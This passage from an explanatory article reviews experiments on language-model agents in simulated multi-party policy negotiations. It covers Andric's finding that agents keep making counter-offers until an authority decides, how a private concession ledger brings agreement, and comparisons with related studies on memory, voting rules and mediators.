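Narrowing to COUNTER fits GPT-5.2 well but not DeepSeek, whose agents made varied moves. DeepSeek would fit only a weaker version of the explanation, in which agents use most of the available moves but rarely make the concessions that close a deal.

Post-training also hasn't removed Gemini's ability to concede. When its agents kept a ledger, 42 of their 45 runs ended in compromise, and the weights were the same as in the baseline runs. At most, post-training has made concessions very unlikely under the baseline prompt. The ledger runs are also rather uniform, so post-training may narrow a model to one kind of ending per prompt, with the prompt determining which one.

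### One defensible move at a time

Andric himself puts less weight on any particular habit. He argues that COUNTER is defensible on almost any single turn, and that a series of defensible moves uses up the time.

An agent has clear reasons to prefer COUNTER. Five issues are open at once, so almost any proposal will contain something that conflicts with the agent's private brief. SUPPORT would mean accepting that part of the proposal, CONCEDE would give up something in the brief, and EXIT would end the agent's influence. OPPOSE protects its interests but offers nothing. COUNTER lets the agent object, propose an improvement and stay within its brief. A human reviewer who saw only that turn would probably approve of it.

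The trouble appears over fifteen turns. Suppose the trade association proposes clear-cut exemptions, and the Public Interest Alliance narrows one of them. Continental restores that exemption to protect its market-making and offers a reporting duty in return. The regulator then tightens the reporting duty, and Apex objects to the cost. Each change addresses a real concern but gives another party a reason to reply. The text may improve, but agreement still requires several parties to stop revising it at about the same time, and no agent is responsible for making that happen.

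Under the labelling rule, agreement can become impossible before the last turn. If the first 13 moves are all counter-offers, concessions on turns 14 and 15 would still fall short of the three needed for compromise, and further short of consensus. Every prompt includes the turn number, which shows that time is running out, but not how many concessions count as a settlement.

This account covers both kinds of failure. GPT-5.2's agents applied the same local logic every time. DeepSeek's agents sometimes backed each other, but one party or another still found a core demand unacceptable at the end. On turn 15, the last of one published run, the Public Interest Alliance tried to remove a single clause and keep the rest. Nobody could respond to the edit, which might have been a useful step on turn 8.

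That last counter-offer is also the account's weakest point. An agent thinking only about the present turn should notice that an offer has no bargaining value when no one is left to reply. The offer makes more sense as a statement to the authority, which will decide from the positions taken, and this brings back the argument that waiting is rational. The transcripts don't show whether an agent keeps countering out of habit or is putting its final position on record.

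The account does fit the scripted agents, since those that conceded more readily as time ran out usually settled. Andric observes that no language model without added scaffolding behaved this way. People often do something similar when they accept an imperfect deal because it is late and the alternative is no deal.

The transcripts are therefore strong evidence against deference as the main cause. Parties counter the authority, the authority counters them, and agents that soften toward the authority appear to soften toward their peers too. The transcripts fit a reluctance to close, which is strongest in GPT-5.2 and less visible in DeepSeek. They can't show whether post-training created that reluctance, because every model Andric tested had already been post-trained.

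### Base models and hidden reasoning

A comparison with base models would help test whether post-training narrowed the agents' behaviour. If it did, base models should concede more often and their endings should vary more. Andric didn't run base models because they rarely keep to the required answer format without examples. The program would have recorded many of their answers as OPPOSE, so the results would have reflected formatting more than bargaining.

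An experimenter may be able to get around this by giving a base model a negotiation transcript that stops just before an agent names its move, then recording the probability the model assigns to each of the five words. The model would not have to produce a well-formed answer. Repeating this with versions of the same model saved before and after each stage of post-training would show whether CONCEDE becomes less likely and at which stage. The experimenter could then draw moves from those probabilities to simulate whole negotiations.

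Such a test would still need human data for comparison, because a base model that concedes half the time is more flexible than a model that never does, but not necessarily more realistic. The transcripts would also have to come from several sources, because a base model continues the text it is given and would probably imitate a history full of counter-offers.

Researchers also can't see why an agent chose a move when the provider hides the model's reasoning. Three agents might all play COUNTER on turn 15, one because it expects a favourable ruling, another because it found one more clause to fix, and a third because it planned to concede but decided that its brief forbade it. With an open-weight model that writes out its reasoning, researchers could read the reasoning before each move, although it doesn't always reveal what caused the choice.

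They could check it by changing the prompt. If an agent's reasoning focuses on the authority's ruling, telling the agent that the ruling will ignore its final position should change its last move. If the reasoning focuses on flaws in the text, the agent should choose SUPPORT when a proposal already meets every item in its brief. Varying the proposer's title while keeping that proposal fixed would test for deference in the same set of runs.

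## Private negotiation notes as a way to reach agreement

Andric found one change to the prompt that usually produced agreement. When every agent kept a ledger, the authority decided only 39 of 180 runs, compared with 314 of 315 runs without one. The briefs, moves and deadline were the same in both groups, so something about keeping a ledger must explain the difference, though it is harder to say what.

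### What an agent writes in its ledger

Before each move, the agent fills in five headings, with at most five sentences under each:

- "My concessions" records what the agent has given up.
- "Their concessions" records what the other parties have given up.
- "Current state" describes where the talks stand.
- "Opponent assessment" gives the agent's view of the other parties.
- "Open issues" lists what the parties still have to settle.

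The agent rewrites all five notes every turn, and the new ledger replaces the old one, so the ledger stays short. No other agent sees it. Andric chose headings that match what negotiation textbooks treat as the core of integrative bargaining, in which parties gain by trading concessions across several issues. He describes the ledger as bookkeeping, but the prompt also asks for an internal monologue, so the agent does some freer thinking too.

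### A run that ends on turn 11

Andric publishes an excerpt from a Gemini run of the original trading-limits case. The run ended in compromise on turn 11, four turns before the deadline. The excerpt includes the public statements but not the ledgers behind them. However, an agent always writes its notes before it picks a move.

Here is an invented example of what Continental Bank might have written on turn 7:

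- *My concessions:* None yet. We asked for a broad market-making exemption.
- *Their concessions:* The trade association now accepts a defined safe harbor instead of open-ended exemptions.
- *Current state:* Most parties are discussing the safe harbor.
- *Opponent assessment:* The regulator wants enforcement but has not rejected the idea.
- *Open issues:* Reporting and enforcement.

An agent that has just written this has a reason to accept the safe harbor (a list of activities that the rule would explicitly allow), because the issues still open matter more to other parties. In the real run, Continental played CONCEDE on turn 7 and accepted a "Bright-Line Safe Harbor" framework to protect its market-making revenue.

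On turn 11 the regulator wrote its own notes and then conceded too, declaring that the key stakeholders agreed and that "the framework is now complete". By then it was calling the framework a "hybrid" and mentioning enforcement mechanisms, so the parties had probably changed the terms after Continental accepted them. A compromise requires three concessions within ten turns, so there was at least one more between turns 2 and 11.

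The regulator's closing statement overlaps heavily with two of the headings, the current state and the open issues. A baseline agent has the same recent turns in its prompt and could reach the same conclusion, but its prompt only requires it to answer the latest proposal, not to review the whole negotiation. One successful transcript can't prove that the review led to agreement, because a group might have conceded for other reasons, so the comparison between conditions is better evidence.

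### How much the ledger helps each model

The table shows how many of 15 runs ended in agreement when the agents kept a ledger.

| Model, with the ledger | Trading limits, divided industry | Trading limits, united front | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Preview | 15 | 15 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 14 | 13 | 14 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 10 | 13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 7 | 13 |

Gemini and DeepSeek settled at least 13 runs in every scenario. Nearly all of their 84 agreements were compromises, and only five were cases of consensus. Their runs also tended to finish early. In the original trading-limits case, about half of Gemini's ledger runs stopped before turn 15, whereas all its baseline runs used the full time.

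The OpenAI models settled less often than Gemini over trading limits, but about as often in the electricity scenario. GPT-5.2 reached 5 agreements over trading limits and 13 over electricity, a gap too large to put down to chance. Perhaps an emergency makes holding out look less reasonable. But Andric collected the OpenAI electricity runs in a separate batch, after a provider outage had ruined the first one, and the provider could have changed the models between batches.

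#### One comparison worked through

Andric uses Fisher's exact test to compare the ledger with provider reasoning. The test gives the probability that chance alone would split the agreements between two groups of runs at least this unevenly.

With Gemini in the original case, all 15 ledger runs ended in agreement and none of the 15 reasoning runs did. If the condition made no difference and 15 of these 30 runs would have ended in agreement anyway, there are 155,117,520 equally likely ways to pick which 15. Only one of them puts every agreement in the ledger group, so the probability of this result is about 6 in a billion.

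For GPT-5.2 in the same scenario, the counts are 5 and 0. The probability that all five would fall in the ledger group by chance is 2.1% (3,003 of the 142,506 ways to pick five runs out of 30). This is much weaker evidence on its own, though GPT-5.2's results in the other two scenarios are in the same direction.

The test only addresses chance. The probability would be just as small if the ledger worked only by giving an agent more space to write.

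### What the controls exclude

Compared with a baseline agent, an agent with a ledger has more room to write, can remember earlier turns, thinks privately before moving, and has headings that draw its attention to concessions. Andric ran controls to separate the effects of these differences.

| Condition | Model | Runs the authority decided |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline with as much room to write as the ledger | Gemini and DeepSeek | 90 of 90 |
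| Three notebooks on other subjects | Gemini | 45 of 45 |
| One of those notebooks | GPT-4.1 | 15 of 15 |
| Free-form scratchpad | Gemini | 15 of 15 |
| Ready-made digest | Gemini | 15 of 15 |
| Ledger, repeated in a new batch | Gemini | 0 of 30 |
| Ledger at three temperatures | Gemini | 0 of 30 |
| Ledger without the vocabulary of concessions | Gemini | 0 of 10 |
| Ledger, with one party given a hardline brief | Gemini | 4 of 15 |

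Clearly, the extra room to write isn't enough to explain the compromises. Randomness isn't enough either, since Gemini's ledger agents compromised in all ten runs at each temperature, from 0.3 to 1.0.

The other notebooks also had five parts, but they covered generic state, process and the form of the message. For the form of the message, the agent wrote a recap of the previous turn, a target tone, checks on clarity and format, and a plan for the message's shape. An agent softened its position in only one of those 15 runs, and that run still failed. Giving agents a private memory is therefore not enough on its own to help.

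These notebooks are quite different from the ledger, however, and an agent busy planning its tone may bargain worse than one with no notes at all. In a closer control, agents would record each party's demands and the reasons behind them, but not their concessions. If those agents also settled, keeping track of the negotiation would be enough to reach agreement, and a record of concessions would be unnecessary.

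With the free-form scratchpad, agents could write whatever they liked before moving. They became slightly more flexible, and at least one agent softened in 7 of the 15 runs. But 209 of their 225 moves were counter-offers, and only one was a concession. Andric ran the scratchpad in July and the original ledger cells in April, so he can't rule out that the model changed in between, though he reports that outcomes stayed stable from batch to batch.

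#### Whether the headings are a hint

The word "concessions" does not explain the compromises. A heading such as "My concessions" might prompt an agent to concede, but when Andric removed the vocabulary of concessions and kept the structure of the notes, all ten runs still ended in compromise.

But a relabelled ledger still has the same five fields to fill in, and an agent may infer from them that each side should give something up. The first version of the preprint acknowledges that the headings may draw attention to matters related to compromise. It is therefore unclear how much the ledger serves as a memory and how much it suggests how to behave.

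The results with the hardline brief are some evidence that agents don't follow such a suggestion blindly. When Andric hardened one party's private instructions, 4 of 15 runs failed, although Gemini's ledger agents had settled all 45 runs of the same scenario with the original briefs at the usual temperature. The other 11 hardline runs ended in compromise, but the hardline party may not have given way in them, because the label requires concessions from only two of the five parties.

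#### A shorter ledger

The first version also reports what happened with an overly compact ledger. The authority decided 9 of 10 runs, almost as in the baseline.

This result complicates the latest version's main conclusion that one factor, "the model writing negotiation-structured memory", separates the groups that settle from those that don't. An agent with a compact ledger also writes its own notes about the negotiation, so if it still fails, settling must also depend on how much the notes contain. Ten runs are few, but a rise from no failures to nine in ten is large enough to take seriously.

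Nearly all these controls used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Preview, a small model and the one the ledger helped most, in a single scenario. A small model may especially need help keeping track of five parties and five issues. GPT-5.2, which gained least from the ledger over trading limits, wasn't in any of the notebook, scratchpad or digest controls, so its failures could have a different cause.

### Whether the agent has to write the notes itself

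Andric writes in the abstract of the latest version that "the same notes supplied ready-made change nothing". If this were right, writing the notes would matter more than the information in them, and giving a group of agents a good summary would not help them settle.

To test it, he had the program compile a digest and add it to the baseline prompt. The digest listed each time a party had softened, and the turns remaining. Over 15 Gemini runs, the agents played COUNTER on all 225 turns, so they were even more rigid than agents with the free-form scratchpad.

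But the digest did not contain the same notes as a ledger in a successful run, which records concessions, a view of the other parties and a list of open issues. Nobody conceded anything in these runs, so the digest's list of concessions stayed empty and only the number of turns left changed. The digest would not have listed any open issues even if someone had conceded.

At the start of a run, nobody has conceded anything, so agents with a ledger also have nothing to record under the first two headings. They still begin to concede, while agents with the digest don't, so a list of past concessions can't be what prompts the first one. Possible causes include the other three headings, the monologue and the act of writing, but this control doesn't separate them.

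*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that a ready-made record can change behaviour when its content is right. The researchers had copies of the same model play games for up to 500 rounds, and varied how many past rounds the players could see. In these games, each player is tempted to act selfishly, though everyone does better over time by cooperating.

Showing models more past rounds reduced cooperation in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for instance, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time when it could see two past rounds and 20.6% when it could see eighty. When Liu and colleagues replaced the visible history with an invented record of cooperation of the same length, cooperation largely recovered.

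The digest raises a similar concern. A digest that reports no concessions after ten turns is a record of refusals to cooperate, and could give an agent one more reason to stand firm. The games are much simpler than a negotiation over five issues, so the comparison is only a reason to test how the digest's content affects agents.

#### Three ways to test it

The most direct test would have a separate model read an agent's brief and the public history, write all five notes, and give them to the agent before the agent moves. If the agents then settle about as often as they do with ledgers they write themselves, the content of the notes is enough. If they keep playing COUNTER, the act of writing probably matters.

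An experimenter could also copy the ledger from a successful run, as it stood just before the first concession, and give it to a baseline agent along with that run's public history. Unlike the digest, these notes are certain to have preceded a concession.

In the opposite test, agents would write their own ledgers, but the program would delete each one as soon as the agent had moved. If the agents still settled, the ledger would be helping them think in a structured way before each move, and its use as a memory would be incidental. That is quite plausible, because each agent seems to have only three moves in a run and so has little to remember.

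### Combining the ledger with provider reasoning

If the ledger supplies something that provider reasoning lacks, agents with both should still settle. Andric tested this combination in the original trading-limits case, and the result was different for each of the three models.

| Model | Agreements with the ledger alone | Agreements with both | Unusable moves with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 14 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 19% |
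| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Preview | 15 of 15 | 7 of 15 | about 21% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 of 15 | 0 of 15 | at least 64% |

DeepSeek is the most informative case. In the main comparison, it never reached agreement in this scenario when it had only provider reasoning, but it usually did when it also had the ledger, even though almost a fifth of its recorded moves were objections that the program had inserted.

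Andric no longer interprets GPT-5.2's result as reasoning overriding the ledger, because of how the labelling rule works. If inserted objections made up 64% of the last ten moves, as they did across all the runs, fewer than four of those moves would be the model's own, and three of them would have to be concessions for a run to succeed. The runs would almost certainly have failed regardless of GPT-5.2's goal.

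Gemini falls between the two. It gave unusable answers only slightly more often than DeepSeek, yet it lost more than half its agreements, so faulty formatting probably doesn't explain the whole loss. Liu and colleagues found something similar in their games, where cooperation often declined less when they stopped the models from writing out their reasoning. Deliberation may give some models more chance to find reasons not to concede, and those reasons would then work against the effect of a ledger.

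### An existence proof, not a remedy

Andric calls the ledger an "existence proof" and doesn't recommend it as a way to repair simulated negotiations. Some groups settle under the same protocol and labelling rule, so a group that never settles is failing at an achievable task. He had already shown this for simple programs with his scripted agents, and the ledger shows it for the language models themselves.

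In the first version, he called the ledger "the clearest sampler-qualified condition", meaning that it came closest to being fit for simulating people. He has since withdrawn that endorsement, partly because a group that almost always compromises is also unlike real negotiators.

His reluctance makes most sense when the agents are meant to simulate people. Someone who wants agents to close deals for clients has less reason to care whether they behave like people, but would need to know whether the deals were good, and no outcome in the scenarios is assigned a value.

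### Other experiments with private notes

Studies with known payoffs can show more about the quality of deals. The closest in design to the ledger is *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), which adapted negotiation exercises from a business school and gave agents two private aids. The first tracks the state of the talks and what the other side seems to want, and the second sets goals and tactics for each round.

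In one exercise, two copies of a model negotiate a job offer with several terms, over at most six rounds. If they don't agree, each side falls back on its best alternative. The score is the fraction of the greatest possible joint gain that the two sides capture. Pairs of trained students averaged 0.874.

| Model | Without the aids | With the aids |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.960 | 0.970 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.924 | 0.941 |
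| GPT-4.1 | 0.805 | 0.895 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.903 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 | 0.860 |

The aids helped models that had started below the students and made little difference to those already above them. The ledger similarly helped a small Gemini model more than GPT-5.2, but diminishing returns can't explain why it helped GPT-5.2 so little in the negotiations over trading limits. GPT-5.2 had little room to improve in the job exercise, but it had plenty in Andric's baseline, where it never reached agreement.

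Zhu and colleagues also included only models that had already shown they could complete this kind of deal. Their results are evidence that structured notes can improve agreements, but they leave open whether the notes can produce agreement in negotiations that would otherwise fail.

#### Recording and planning

Some evidence suggests notes help most when an agent uses them to decide what to do next. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) tests groups of agents on joint tasks that involve no bargaining. When the researchers removed the private scratchpad, Gemini 3.1 Pro's coordination score fell from 17.5% to 13.1%, while its score on more basic progress barely changed. Gemini had used the scratchpad to plan ahead. The scratchpad made less difference to the performance of Gemma, Google's open-weight model, which mostly wrote one-line summaries of information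 it would see again on the next turn.

Plain records of recent steps had no measurable effect in *DPBench* (2026), where five agents compete for shared resources and can block one another. The agents deadlocked in 90% of runs without any memory, 85% when they could see the last three steps, and 90% when they could see the last five. *DPBench* treats this as a null result from a small sample (20 runs for each kind of memory), not as proof that memory is useless.

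These findings suggest an explanation for the ledger's effect that doesn't depend on the agent writing it. The "Open issues" heading works as a to-do list of the points the group must still settle to reach a deal. The digest and the notebook about message form contain nothing comparable. Removing that heading from the ledger would be a simple way to test this explanation.

#### Assessing the opponent

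Evidence is mixed on whether the "Opponent assessment" heading helps. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports substantial improvements from a prompt that makes the agent infer what the other side believes at each stage of a negotiation.

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that agents given information about the other side's preferences used it early and accurately, but didn't reliably get better deals. They often offered what the other side valued without asking for something they themselves valued in return. Requiring agents to state, before each offer, what they were conceding and what they wanted back made individual turns look more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient.

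The two results may not conflict, since a reminder could help an agent that ignores its opponent, while one that already understands its opponent needs something else. But the second result suggests that agents that keep a careful ledger of concessions may agree more often and still settle for deals worth less than they could have reached.

An agent can only learn which concessions were worth making if it finds out what happened afterwards. In *TradeWar* (2026), a benchmark for trade negotiations, the memory stores each deal with its later effects, and the program retrieves the most useful records first. A separate reflection step flags signed deals that achieved little. When the benchmark adds memory, opponent modelling, planning and reflection one at a time, memory of past dealings alone isn't enough. Andric's agents never get this feedback, because a run ends with a label and nobody carries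 out the deal.

#### Notes in the five-party talks without an authority

Sarker and colleagues reported agreement in 41.5% to 99.5% of their five-party games. Their prompts make the contrast with the seemingly much lower baseline rate in Andric's study less striking. Before proposing a deal, an agent writes two or three sentences on a private scratchpad. The prompt suggests that it consider what each other party values, how they have voted, what they said was missing when they rejected a deal, which of its own favourites it can give up with little loss, and which deal "has a real chance of passing rather than merely suiting you".

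This overlaps heavily with the ledger, and the agents received it even when the researchers gave them no information about trust. It is therefore fairer to compare the five-party talks with Andric's ledger runs, 78% of which ended in agreement. Given that rate, the absence of an authority no longer seems to be the obvious reason the five-party talks succeeded.

The scratchpad prompt also gives more direction than the ledger, in which an agent records where the negotiation stands. Sarker and colleagues tell the proposer to look for a deal that others will accept. Their agents may have settled because they took stock of the talks, or simply because they were told to look for such a deal.

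## Voting rules, shared information and cooperative instructions

An agent can know which deal the others want and still not propose it. Ali found this in games where one language model plays three representatives choosing a plan for their groups. One representative publicly requests a plan, another picks one plan to put to a vote, and all three vote. In the main version, the plan fails if anyone votes no, and each group receives a fixed fallback payoff without an authority deciding the outcome.

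The payoffs below come from a game with Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B model. The first representative controls the ballot, and the second makes the request.

| Plan | First group | Second group | Third group | Groups that beat the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested by the second representative | 51 | 58 | 60 | 3 |
| Offered by the first representative | 77 | 33 | 71 | 2 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 | 3 |
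| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 | 0 |

The second representative voted no because its group would have received 33 points instead of 42, so everyone got the fallback. The first representative's group ended up with 41 points. It could have had 51 under the requested plan or 57 under the other compromise, which would still have left both other groups better off than the fallback.

A list of the votes would make the second representative look like the obstacle, although it had asked for a plan that helped all three groups. Only the first representative could put that plan on the ballot. In separate experiments, Ali changed the number of votes an offer needs and what the proposer sees before choosing.

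### Majority rule and unanimity

Ali tested the voting rules with GPT-4.1 on 12 games in which the groups' interests conflicted. Each game had eight plans, exactly one of which benefited all three groups. The representative with the ballot made an opening offer, the other two replied with counter-offers, and the first then made a final offer. Ali ran each ending twice, once with the counter-offers alone and once with the accompanying messages as well, which gives 24 votes under each rule.

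Under majority rule, 15 of the 24 offers passed, and each left one group worse off than the fallback. Under unanimity, only two passed, and both were good for everyone.

Unanimity protected the groups mainly by blocking bad offers. If Ali had required three yes votes in the majority games and nobody had behaved differently, all 15 harmful deals would have failed. The stricter rule did little to produce better offers. The proposers put the one good compromise to a vote twice in 24 attempts, when choosing at random among eight plans would have produced it about three times. The other two representatives never suggested it in their 24 counter-offers.

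The agents had no trouble in six further games where one plan was best for everybody. They passed it every time under both rules.

If an authority settled every failed vote and the agents behaved the same way, the authority would decide 9 of the 24 votes under majority rule and 22 of the 24 under unanimity. A designer who only wanted fewer authority decisions would therefore choose majority rule, but each of the 15 settlements the agents reached would sacrifice a group. Three voters can't use a threshold between a majority and unanimity, but larger committees can, as the one on aircraft lavatories did.

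A new threshold would not carry over directly to Andric's negotiations, because his agents never vote on a text. When he relabelled finished runs under other thresholds, he changed how he counted them, not what the agents were trying to achieve. To test a voting rule, he would have to show the agents a draft and tell them how many must accept it.

### Showing the proposer who gains

Ali's other experiment left the voting rule at unanimity and tried to improve the offer. For each plan *p*, he counted the groups that would do better than under the fallback:

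G(*p*) = the number of groups *i* for which *u*ᵢ(*p*) > *u*ᵢ(fallback),

where *u*ᵢ is the payoff to group *i*. If representatives vote for their groups' interests, only a plan with G = 3 can pass.

In each of 60 new games, two copies of the proposer saw the same payoffs, the same request and the same reminder that an offer needed three yes votes. One copy also saw G for every plan. Each copy made an offer, and fresh voters who never saw the counts voted on it.

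| Whether a plan good for all three groups passed | Games |
|---|---|
| Only when the proposer saw the counts | 26 |
| Only when it did not | 1 |
| In both versions | 5 |
| In neither version | 28 |

Mutually beneficial agreements rose from 6 to 31 out of 60, an increase of 41.7 percentage points (95% interval 18.8 to 58.5).

The counts gave the proposer no new information, since it could have worked them out by comparing each payoff with the fallback. The problem was the proposer's choice of which offers to put to the vote. The voters, who saw their own two payoffs side by side, compared them without error. They approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the representative whose group stood to lose voted no on all 83 others.

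The improvement only brought the model up to about chance. Two of the four plans in each game benefited everyone, so a proposer that picked at random would have offered one of them in about 30 of the 60 games. With the counts, the model did so in 31. Without them, it did far worse than chance, and its errors were systematic. In all 83 rejected offers, the proposer had chosen the plan that would have benefited its own group most if it had passed.

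The counts may therefore have stopped the model from fixating on the biggest number without leading it to predict votes. Its choices among the good plans also suggest this. It offered the requested plan 17 times and the other compromise 14 times, although the other compromise always gave its own group more. A self-interested agent that forecast the votes would have picked the other compromise every time. Ali notes that choosing any plan marked "3" would have been enough to succeed.

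In all 60 games, the representative who stood to lose had requested a plan that was good for everyone. A rule that automatically put that request on the ballot might have done better still, because voters would always have had such a plan to choose. Ali didn't test this rule with votes.

The effect may not be limited to Qwen. Ali asked GPT-4.1 for new final offers in the 12 unanimous conflict games. With the standard instructions, the model proposed the good compromise once. When it was also given the counts and told to assume that voters support gains and oppose losses, it proposed the compromise nine times. Nobody voted on these offers, and the added instruction makes it hard to attribute the increase to the counts alone.

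Andric's ready-made digest also gave agents extra information, and it changed nothing in 15 runs. But the digest listed past concessions, while Ali's counts showed which plans had a chance of passing. The nearest equivalent in Andric's scenarios would be a note on each draft naming the parties whose red lines the draft crosses. Payoffs were public in Ali's games, but Andric's agents can't see each other's private briefs, so somebody with access to all of them would have to write the note.

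### Knowing the other side's priorities

Sharing private priorities helps less than one might hope. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, a buyer and a seller negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price and colour. Some agents receive a ranked summary of what the other side wants. Each condition has 100 negotiations, run with the model Qwen3-235B. In the table, a party scores 0 for a contract no better than walking away and 1 for its ideal contract.

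| Who knows the other side's priorities | Buyer's average | Seller's average | Talks with no deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the information, the buyer gained and the seller lost, even though the seller's instructions were not to concede what the buyer valued without getting something it cared about in return. The final price was much more closely related to the first price named than to how much either side cared about price.

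All the failed talks were avoidable. Each side's walk-away value was the value of the worst contract it could accept, and the two sides' permitted ranges overlapped on every term, so almost any contract inside the overlap would have been better for both than no sale.

The trade plan, which made agents pair each concession with a demand, didn't solve this. In one example, a buyer offers a 15% down payment if the seller allows $7,000 for the old car. The seller replies that it will include accessories if the allowance goes back to $5,000. Each package makes sense alone, but the second takes back the $7,000 allowance that the first depends on. Andric's agents do much the same when they answer one reasonable counter-proposal with another.

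When agents knew each other's priorities, 13% of talks failed without the trade plan and 20% failed with it. Deals reached with the plan were also no closer to an efficient contract, meaning one that can't be improved for one side without hurting the other. Their average distance from such a contract was 0.058, compared with 0.053 for deals reached without the plan.

The higher failure rate with the plan may be due to chance, since two batches without the plan failed 13% and 5% of the time under identical settings. When the researchers repeated the comparison with DeepSeek-R1, the failure rate was 11% without the plan and 13% with it. The plan didn't reduce failures, but the evidence that it increases them is weak.

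### Telling agents to agree

The car-sale prompts encouraged agreement by telling the agents that making a deal was important and that any contract above the walk-away value was better than none. From turn 31, the prompts also told each agent to accept any offer above that value. The Qwen agents closed between 78% and 95% of their sales under these instructions, so the study can't show how often they would have settled without them.

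*Explicit Cooperation Shapes Human-Like Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* tests the effect of an explicit instruction to cooperate in role-plays where each party has an alternative to fall back on. Without the instruction, the agents' success rate was 50–80% lower than with it, and 50–60% lower than the human performance that past studies report. Among the personality traits given to the agents, agreeableness had a marginal influence and no other trait had a systematic effect.

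This simple change has a large effect, but an agent that agrees too readily may accept a deal it should refuse, as GPT-5.4-Mini often did without reasoning in Sarker and colleagues' five-party games.

Another objection to cooperative prompting, raised by Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *CoopEval*, is that it works only if users or developers choose to apply it. A client can gain by removing the instruction from its own agent if everyone else's agent is accommodating. A researcher who runs all the agents in a simulation doesn't have this problem. But if the simulation is supposed to predict whether a committee will agree, telling its members to cooperate settles much of the question in advance.

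#### Aids that encourage both closing and holding out

The private aids that Zhu and colleagues tested in PieArena give mixed advice about settling. The planning prompt tells an agent to accept once the best available deal meets its criteria. It also recommends opening ambitiously and resisting any offer worse than one the other side has already made.

The effect on agreement depends on the model. In matches between different models, the aids raised Claude Opus 4.5's deal rate from 93.5% to 94.7%, but lowered Grok-3's from 93.3% to 86.8% and Grok-4.1-Fast's from 96.5% to 92.1%.

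The job-offer exercise shows why deal rates matter when judging such aids. The published scores average the joint gain over completed deals only. Some of the improvements disappear if failed talks are counted as zero, since neither side gained anything over its alternative.

| Model | Deals in 20 attempts, without and with the aids | Average joint gain over all 20, without and with |
|---|---|---|
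| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19, 20 | 0.76, 0.90 |
| GPT-5 | 19, 19 | 0.91, 0.92 |
| GPT-5.2 | 19, 18 | 0.88, 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18, 16 | 0.72, 0.72 |
| Grok-3 | 19, 15 | 0.81, 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20, 12 | 0.75, 0.52 |

With the aids, Gemini 2.5 Flash made better deals but far fewer of them. Across all 13 models, the number of deals fell from 240 to 222 out of 260. Zhu and colleagues count a deal only if they can verify it, so a few of the missing deals may be agreements that the two sides recorded differently.

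### Mediators and single drafts

In CoopEval, players may hand their decision to a mediator. The mediator acts for them according to a rule that everybody knows beforehand, without talking to anyone.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each get 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player always scores more by defecting, and every model that Tewolde and colleagues tested defected when playing without help.

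Now suppose a mediator announces that it will cooperate on behalf of both players if both delegate, and defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. If the other player delegates, delegating too earns 2 points, while defecting earns 1. If the other player doesn't delegate, the mediator defects, so delegating earns the same as defecting. A selfish player therefore loses nothing by delegating and may gain.

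Tewolde and colleagues compared four mechanisms across six models and four games of this type. Mediation and contracts (agreements on payments that depend on players' actions) produced more cooperation than repeated play or letting players see each other's past behaviour.

These games have fixed actions and no text to negotiate, but a mediator could apply the same idea to concessions. Continental could privately tell the mediator that it will accept a reporting duty if the Public Interest Alliance accepts the safe harbor. The mediator would reveal this offer only if the Alliance had made the matching one. Neither side would have to concede first, the requirement on which Andric's reciprocal scripts stalled, and a failed offer would not weaken either side's position before the authority.

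Contracts could have saved the plan that failed in Ali's example. The offered plan had the highest total, 181 points against 169 for the requested one. If the first group had paid the second 10 points, the payoffs would have been 67, 43 and 71. All three groups would have done better than under the fallback, and the first would also have done better than under either compromise. Ali's rules didn't allow such payments, and many real disputes don't either. For example, a public-interest group can't reasonably accept payment to drop its objection to a loophole.

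#### Mediators who join the conversation

*ProMediate* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested a mediator that decides when to speak and what to say. It used six teaching cases from Harvard Law School's Program on Negotiation, each with several parties and topics, and language models played the parties. In the hardest setting, the parties hold firm positions and put their own interests first.

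GPT-4.1 scored how far each pair of parties agreed at each point, from 0 to 1. Liu and colleagues measured progress as the average score over the last ten turns minus the average over the first ten. In the hardest setting, consensus rose by 10.65% with a mediator designed to recognise social and emotional obstacles, and by 7.01% with a generic one. They report that these competitive groups gained the most from having a mediator rather than none, though the groups' results were also more erratic.

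Human annotators gave the scoring some basic support: shown two excerpts, they agreed with the model 91% of the time about which contained more consensus. But the score includes tone and willingness to compromise as well as the terms, so it can rise because the parties have become more polite. A ten-point rise also doesn't show how many groups would have signed any agreement, since a group could score higher and still leave every issue to an authority.

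#### One draft instead of many

Human mediators sometimes use a single-text procedure. The mediator writes one draft and asks the parties what is wrong with it, but they may not propose their own. After several revisions, the mediator asks each party to accept or reject the draft. Andric's agents keep negotiating until time runs out because they answer drafts with new drafts, which this procedure would not allow.

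The closest experiment with language-model agents is in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025). A mediator drafts a proposal, the parties respond, and the mediator issues a final solution. The experiment included more than 14,000 simulated mediations based on 330 real disputes. Parties that followed a collaborating strategy succeeded in 93% of cases. With a different strategy, the success rate was 29% when one party used it and 11% when all of them did.

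These comparisons vary the parties' behaviour but keep the mediator, so they don't measure what the mediator or the single draft contributes. They do suggest that a drafting procedure won't produce agreement between parties determined not to settle.

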